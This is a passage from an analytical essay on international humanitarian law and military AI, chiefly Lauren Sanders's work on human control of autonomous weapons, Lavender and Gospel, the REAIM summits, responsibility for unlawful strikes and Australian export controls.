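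Some of the controls may not belong to the state. In Opinio Juris, Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey describe a dispute that began in February 2026 between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic over the limits companies place on military uses of their models. The Cove treats the dispute as an example of what happens when a supplier changes midway, and suggests that Australia define when a new or retrained model triggers another legal review.

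### The case for human judgement at the time

Those who want a treaty on meaningful human control focus on how well the decision to kill is made. Peter Asaro, whom Devitt quotes, wrote in 2012 that the person who verifies a target and initiates lethal force must be trained, well informed and accountable, and must have "sufficient time to be deliberative". The ICRC's position, as Devitt summarizes it, is that humans must be able to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and to intervene or deactivate them in time, and that states should ban those that select and attack people. The ICRC holds this position partly because the weapons' effects are unpredictable and partly for ethical reasons. Better sensors could make the effects more predictable but would not satisfy someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to select a person to kill. Sanders treats such ethical limits as a separate matter,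 which states could also build into the system of control.

A treaty could define meaningful human control to include limits on area, duration and type of target, which Sanders would also count as control. Sanders and the ICRC disagree about what should happen after launch. If jamming cuts the operator's link to the drone hunting for lorries, the ICRC's position seems to require the drone to stop. Under Sanders's view, it could lawfully continue if the limits set beforehand were good enough.

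Decision-support systems raise a different problem. A human approves each strike, but critics say that speed and volume can make this approval meaningless. Khachatryan, an international lawyer, writes that targeting algorithms have compressed decisions from days to minutes and sometimes seconds. The campaign group Article 36 sees a pattern of "an increased volume of attacks with scant human evaluation", and argues that imagined benefits for civilians should not outweigh the harm that has occurred. Conn et al. (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warn that decision-support systems could greatly increase civilian deaths and still fall outside rules written for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the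 basis for targeting decisions, until states agree on rules and safeguards.

According to *AI warfare demands a new era of humanitarian law*, US forces struck roughly 2,000 targets in the first four days of the 2026 war in Iran, reportedly killing more than 1,100 civilians, including 181 children. That is about one target every three minutes. These figures do not show how long anyone spent on a given target, since many teams work at once in such a campaign, or how many of the strikes relied on AI.

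### Lavender, Gospel and the limits of review

The best-known dispute concerns Lavender and Gospel, which the Israel Defense Forces used in Gaza. Lavender helped identify suspected militants, and Gospel proposed buildings and other structures to attack. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the military relied heavily on such lists and approved targets very quickly.

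The Cove cites reports that officers spent about twenty seconds on each Lavender recommendation and treated it as equal to human analysis. Two other disputed figures, a list of 37,000 people and an error rate of 10 per cent, would together mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. Few people could find those errors by spending twenty seconds on each name. The IDF called the reported figures "baseless in fact" and described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence and helps human analysts. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of how officers checked the names.

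Assaad and Dorsey accept that AI tools contributed to civilian harm in Gaza, but they argue that Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review. A reviewer might find nothing unlawful in a program that sorts intelligence and suggests names. The violation would come later, if officers treated a suggestion as a verified target or ignored nearby civilians. A tool's purpose can also change. The US system Maven began as software for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting, so a review of its original use would not have covered targeting.

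This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on reviews alone, but Sanders, like Assaad and Dorsey, wants legal controls throughout a system's life, from planning and design through development to deployment. She also mentions people's well-documented tendency to trust machines too much. Her system of controls includes later stages, such as rules of engagement and after-action evaluation, that could in principle limit how many recommendations an officer handles or require independent verification.

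Assaad and Dorsey regard human control as essential at each stage of targeting, including the engagement, and say that AI cannot replace human judgement, whereas Sanders thinks the law does not necessarily require direct human control during the engagement. Assaad and Dorsey are also more pessimistic about the technology, and doubt that engineers can build safeguards for proportionality into these systems at all. Sanders's proposal for human control in advance partly avoids that objection, since a drone that may attack only on an empty road does not have to weigh lives against military advantage. She offers no technical answer to the objection for strikes in towns.

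### Mosul, Libya and current wars

Sanders has said less in public about particular operations than about the rules. She discussed the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in *Precautions in attack and coalition operations in Mosul*, an episode of Law and the Future of War, the podcast she edits. The episode covered when a precaution is feasible and how the duty to take precautions fits with the freedom of action that military necessity allows. Both questions matter for AI, because a tool that makes it easy to check for civilians could also make that check feasible, and so compulsory. She also gave a conference paper in 2023 on using AI to reduce cognitive bias and civilian harm. This topic usefully balances the literature on automation bias, since tired or frightened people misjudge targets too.

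People often cite the drone attacks in Libya as the first use of an autonomous weapon in combat. A post by Sanders's co-author Copeland in Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) cites a 2021 UN panel report on the attacks. The panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used a Kargu-2 drone against the supply convoys of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel did not establish that the drone had selected its targets without an operator, so the case is weaker evidence of autonomous weapon use than the later one near Bakhmut.

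Sanders does not appear to have published a view on AI-assisted strikes in Ukraine, Gaza or Iran. Her framework suggests questions she might ask about them, but it does not show whether she considers any of them lawful.

### The REAIM summits and the Geneva talks

Sanders has contributed to the wider debate on regulation by writing about the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a Call to Action, and the second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action. Before the Seoul meeting, Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) that it was "unlikely to deliver".

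In their 2024 article on the summit, Assaad and Sanders were more sympathetic but also found progress slow. They blame this on the lack of a shared understanding of what responsible military AI looks like. Sanders makes a similar complaint about the system of control, that states have plenty of principles and too few standards. Assaad and Sanders list "appropriate human involvement" in developing, deploying and using military AI among the summit's themes. The word "appropriate" leaves open whether a person must be involved at the moment of attack, which may be why states that disagree about this could support the same text.

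The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was supposed to turn the principles into action, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). The outcome document, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), stresses cooperation, capacity-building and sharing good practices. These commitments are not binding, but they have had some effect on national policy, since Australia's March 2026 policy says it implements the first two summits' documents.

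Australia has been more reluctant about new law. The Cove notes that Australia did not join the 42 states that made a joint statement to the GGE in September 2025 in favour of meaningful human control. It describes Australia's position as close to that of the United States and the United Kingdom, with which Australia has co-sponsored working papers. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons* quotes the government as saying that it "remains to be convinced new international law is required", but argues that new rules are necessary because the drafters of the older ones never conceived of autonomy in weapons.

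The GGE works by consensus, and the campaign group SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) accuses a handful of states of abusing that requirement to block agreement. According to Digital Watch, Russia told the GGE in 2019 that existing law already limits autonomous weapons and needs no update. The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Before it opened, Travers wrote in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (2026) that states would discuss there what could form the basis of a future instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The Asser Institute wrote on the opening day that governments had to choose whether to begin negotiating binding rules.

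## Responsibility for unlawful harm

Whatever states decide in Geneva, courts and governments already have to work out who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills people unlawfully. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, calls it "undisputed" that humans must keep responsibility for these weapons, because nobody can hold a machine accountable. The dispute is about which humans are responsible, and under which law. Sanders and Copeland covered this most fully in their 2021 Articles of War post, *Holding Autonomy to Account*, which deals with states, individuals and manufacturers. The post surveys problems, and several of its most important passages are questions it leaves unanswered.

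### What a state owes

IHL places the main burden on states. A state must give its commanders access to legal advisers, train its forces in the law and act against breaches. Sanders and Copeland conclude that operators, commanders and their lawyers must understand an autonomous weapon's limits well enough to use it lawfully and intervene where necessary. If the weapon still causes unlawful death or destruction, the state may have to pay compensation under the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907 and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I.

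Under Article 91, a state is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and a claimant need not prove that any of them had criminal intent. Suppose a drone sent to destroy ammunition lorries burns a bread van and kills the driver. The state could owe compensation if its forces launched the drone without taking feasible precautions, even if every officer involved meant well. It would probably owe nothing if they took those precautions and made a reasonable mistake, because IHL does not forbid all mistakes.

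Sanders and Copeland mention one rarely used way to investigate, an inquiry by the international fact-finding commission under Article 90 of the Protocol. The commission could examine the state's internal weapons review, and might reveal that the state decided to skip the review or set low standards.

An inquiry needs evidence, so Sanders and Copeland want states developing a weapon to consider its ability to keep records. Some neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current AI, leave no usable trace of why they produced a given output, but with others, engineers can work back from the output to the inputs. Sanders and Copeland ask whether the records must be good enough for a criminal investigation or need only show who started the system. A launch log would identify the officer who sent the drone, but a prosecutor would also want the camera images, the software version,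 the limits the officer set and the test results the officer had seen, all stored in a way that a court could trust.

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that such records could make accountability stronger than it is now. Fear, time pressure and faulty memory make human decisions in combat opaque too, whereas a system can log the information it processed and the options it rejected. Such logs would be useful evidence, but they do not show what the commander understood, and the state under investigation usually holds them. In a 2026 Articles of War post, Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum notes that victims who sue may find the evidence nearly impossible to obtain, especially when the system's design and training data are classified.

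### The commander who knew

A criminal court generally has to establish what was in the accused person's mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets the default requirement. Sanders and Copeland give it as "intent or knowledge", but the Statute says "intent and knowledge". The error matters less than it might seem because Article 30's definitions of the two terms overlap. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and that awareness also counts as knowledge.

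Sanders and Copeland consider a commander who deploys a weapon designed to recognize civilians by the clues from the Galić case, such as clothing and movement. The commander knows the weapon cannot do this where it will operate, and it kills civilians. They ask whether this could satisfy Article 30 and make the commander guilty of the war crime of wilful killing, but they do not say that it would.

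The answer probably depends on what else the commander knew. If the weapon was going to a crowded market, civilian deaths were practically certain and the prosecutor would have a strong case. If the commander believed that the civilians had left, their deaths were only a risk. ICC judges have read "will occur" in Article 30 as requiring virtual certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is not enough, although the Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness in Galić. Test results could help the prosecutor. An officer who had read that two-thirds of the vehicles a drone flags near a town are civilian, and who launched it there with no human check, could hardly claim that civilian deaths were unexpected.

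The choice of charge would matter as well. Wilful killing covers people whom the Geneva Conventions protect, which lawyers usually take to mean people in enemy hands. A prosecutor might therefore prefer to charge the commander with directing an attack against civilians, or with launching an attack knowing it would cause clearly excessive harm. The commander could answer the first of these two charges by arguing that the intended target was always the enemy.

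Sanders and Copeland also suggest that a commander can consider it lawful to use a system in a particular operation if the state has determined that the system identifies civilians at least as well as the law requires of a human. This is fair to the commander, but it shifts attention to whoever set the standard and tested the system against it.

### Manufacturers and scattered work

Different people design, program, train, test and deploy an algorithm, and some of them do not know how or when it will be used. Critics of aerial bombing complain that its long "kill chain" dilutes individual responsibility, and Sanders and Copeland think autonomous systems disperse it even more. They expect that mistakes may accumulate and will be hard to trace.

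The bread van example shows how this could happen. An engineer chose a camera that performs poorly at dusk. A contractor trained the software on very few pictures of delivery vans. Testers tested the drone at midday, and a reviewer approved it for daylight only, but a later update removed that warning from the operator's screen. The commander launched it at seven in the evening. Each person made at most a small mistake, and none knew that a civilian would die. Australia's system of control spreads accountability in the same way, which is a weakness.

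The law on manufacturers is especially unsettled. Sanders and Copeland say it is uncertain whether negligence law, which imposes the ordinary civil duty to take reasonable care, applies in armed conflict, and to whom. They are equally unsure about the reach of product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for defective goods. In the United States, a military contractor has a defence if it followed government-approved specifications and warned of the dangers it knew about. Some commentators consider the link between a developer and a battlefield death too remote for criminal responsibility.

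Sanders and Copeland found little help in cases about self-driving cars, which in 2021 suggested that a human at the controls was generally responsible, rather than the developer. The case law has since become more mixed. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software, although the driver had admitted to being distracted. A family whose relative died in a foreign army's drone strike would find it much harder to get a case before a jury.

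A design flaw may also stay hidden for years. Sanders and Copeland give the example of an undisclosed bias in how a system identifies people of a particular gender or ethnic group. By the time it causes an unlawful death, the programmer may have left the company, and the armed forces may have put the software into a weapon nobody had imagined when the programmer wrote it.

Walker-Munro, another Queensland researcher, has examined civil claims more closely. In *Do androids dream of a duty of care* (2022), Walker-Munro argues for civil liability for autonomous military systems in Australia and observes that scholars have given very little attention to remedies for negligence. The University of Queensland's *Research Papers* page also lists an article by Walker-Munro on strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays without proof of carelessness. Strict liability would avoid much of the tracing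 problem, but it would compensate victims without punishing anyone, and manufacturers might pass the cost on to the governments that buy from them.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon did, because the programmers could not foresee its actions, the commander did not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Mako's post contains a current legal version of the argument. Programmers can say they did not anticipate a failure in combat, while commanders can say they had no effective control over an independent machine. Victims who try to sue the state often find that it is immune.

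The claim is most persuasive when everyone has behaved reasonably. A drone might pass its tests and be used by a careful commander within the approved limits, yet destroy a column of refugees because of a combination of light and movement that nobody thought to test. A soldier who did this deliberately would be committing a war crime, but here there may be no crime, and perhaps no breach of IHL for which the state must pay. Because ignorance protects people from conviction, commanders and companies also have a reason not to look too closely at how their systems might fail.

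Soldiers who make honest mistakes usually escape punishment too, so machines are not the only reason that killings go unpunished. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that in almost every case some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon and for everything that follows. This is convincing as a moral claim, but a person can be morally responsible for a decision without having the state of mind required for a criminal conviction.

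Sanders and Copeland's account of state responsibility is the best answer to the claim that nobody is responsible, since a state can be liable even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The GGE affirmed in 2022 that states bear responsibility for their wrongful acts, including those involving autonomous weapons. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* describes this side of the law as relatively underexplored compared with the debate about individual responsibility. Mako doubts that a machine's unpredictable acts are always attributable to the state. But members of the state's own forces decide to launch the weapon, and in most cases that seems enough to attribute its acts to the state.

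Sanders and Copeland's test case also suggests that at least some commanders who knowingly deploy defective systems can be held criminally liable. Mako is inconsistent about command responsibility, the doctrine that punishes commanders for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes. Mako writes that it "fails when applied to AWS" but later recommends it for commanders who deploy weapons with foreseeable and serious defects. A drone cannot commit a crime, so it fits poorly into the role of a subordinate. Charging the commander directly for the decision to launch would be simpler.

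Cases where the commander was careful, or where many small mistakes together caused the harm, are harder to deal with. Sanders and Copeland suggest that states consider assigning responsibility at particular points in a system's design, programming or use, and setting standards for each. Australia's Accountable Officers are a step in this direction. Mako would go further, with compulsory logging and a scheme that divides liability among programmers, manufacturers and commanders according to the risks each took on. Both approaches would make it easier to identify who is responsible after a failure, but they would not make an unforeseeable accident a crime, and it would be unjust to do so.

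Sanders has kept working on the subject. Her University of Queensland profile, *Dr Lauren Sanders*, lists a 2024 workshop report by Sanders, Cavdarski and Liivoja, *Responsibility for military autonomous systems*, and another on assurance for military systems that use AI. In *International Criminal Law and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an episode of the podcast Law and the Future of War, she interviewed Marta Bo, who studies criminal responsibility for war crimes involving these weapons. Specialists still regard the problem as serious. The Lieber Institute's *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026) records a panel on the "Crisis of Legal Responsibility and Accountability".

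### Prosecuting war crimes in Ukraine

*Accountability and Ukraine*, Sanders's March 2022 post for the Lieber Institute, explains why even an obvious culprit may never face trial. It appeared two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion and touches on AI only when discussing deepfakes, which make it harder to authenticate online videos as evidence.

The ICC tries only the gravest cases and leaves the rest to states, so Sanders thought most prosecutions would depend on Russia and Ukraine trying their own forces. Russia was unlikely to hand over its soldiers. Investigators in a war zone also struggle to reach crime scenes before they are destroyed and to preserve the evidence. The ICC could not try Russia's leaders for the crime of aggression, because neither country was then a party to the Rome Statute and Russia could veto a referral by the UN Security Council.

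Sanders also stresses that many breaches of IHL are not crimes. Ukraine broke the law by posting videos of captured Russian soldiers, which exposed them to public curiosity, but this was neither an offence under the Rome Statute nor a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions. The distinction matters for autonomous weapons, although Sanders does not discuss them in the post. The Rome Statute does not make failing to take precautions a separate crime. A commander who launched a drone without making feasible checks could therefore violate Article 57 of the Protocol without committing a crime that the ICC can try.

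Later figures suggest that her caution was justified. According to the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *A Pursuit of Justice*, Ukraine had registered more than 128,000 cases of Russian war crimes and had brought 530 charges in its domestic courts. That is about one charge for every 240 cases, although a single charge may cover several cases. The ICC had also issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin. Sanders had argued that warrants are useful even without an arrest, because they isolate the accused and restrict their travel.

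### Australian export controls

Governments can also try to prevent unlawful harm by controlling who obtains the technology. In their 2021 post, Sanders and Copeland ask what responsibility a company bears if it knowingly exports an autonomous weapon to a state that relies on the company's assurances about IHL. States have different obligations, so an assurance that is correct for one buyer may be wrong for another.

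*Australia's defense export control regime and critical technologies* (Sanders, 2024) is mainly about national security, not liability for unlawful strikes, and covers AI as one of several sensitive technologies. Australia's controls centre on a list of military and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Sanders thinks lists work badly for AI because they quickly go out of date and developers can easily repurpose civilian software. Her example is a program for identifying pastries that developers adapted within a year to detect cancer cells. Much of the software is open source, and no export rules cover its training data. Controlling specialized hardware, such as advanced chips, can be more effective.

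Sanders also warns that limits built into an AI system cannot guarantee that people will follow IHL when using it, and that a buyer can easily repurpose an exported system. This is an important limit on her other proposals, because legal reviews and the system of control both depend on an armed force that wants to obey the law, and an exporter may know little about whether its customer does.

She nevertheless concludes that Australia's existing regime could cope with these technologies with minor amendments, though she suggests considering some structural changes. A 2018 review by Vivienne Thom had found the regime unfit for dual-use technology, and the government had accepted its recommendations but had not yet carried them out. Sanders observes that the amendments proposed in 2023 dealt almost entirely with protecting access to controlled technology. A second review, the Australian Department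 of Defence's *Independent Review of the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012* (2024), made ten more recommendations in December 2023.

Parliament passed the amending Act on 27 March 2024, five weeks after Sanders's article was published. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 and Defence Trade Legislation Amendment Regulations* (2024) presents the Act as a way to safeguard Australian technology amid competition between major powers. Keeping technology from rivals is a different aim from ensuring that approved customers use it lawfully.

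In November 2023, during the war in Gaza, Sanders wrote in The Conversation that the public knew very little about Australia's weapons exports. The article was about arms exports in general, not AI, but the same secrecy would make it hard for victims of an exported autonomous weapon to find out which company had supplied it.
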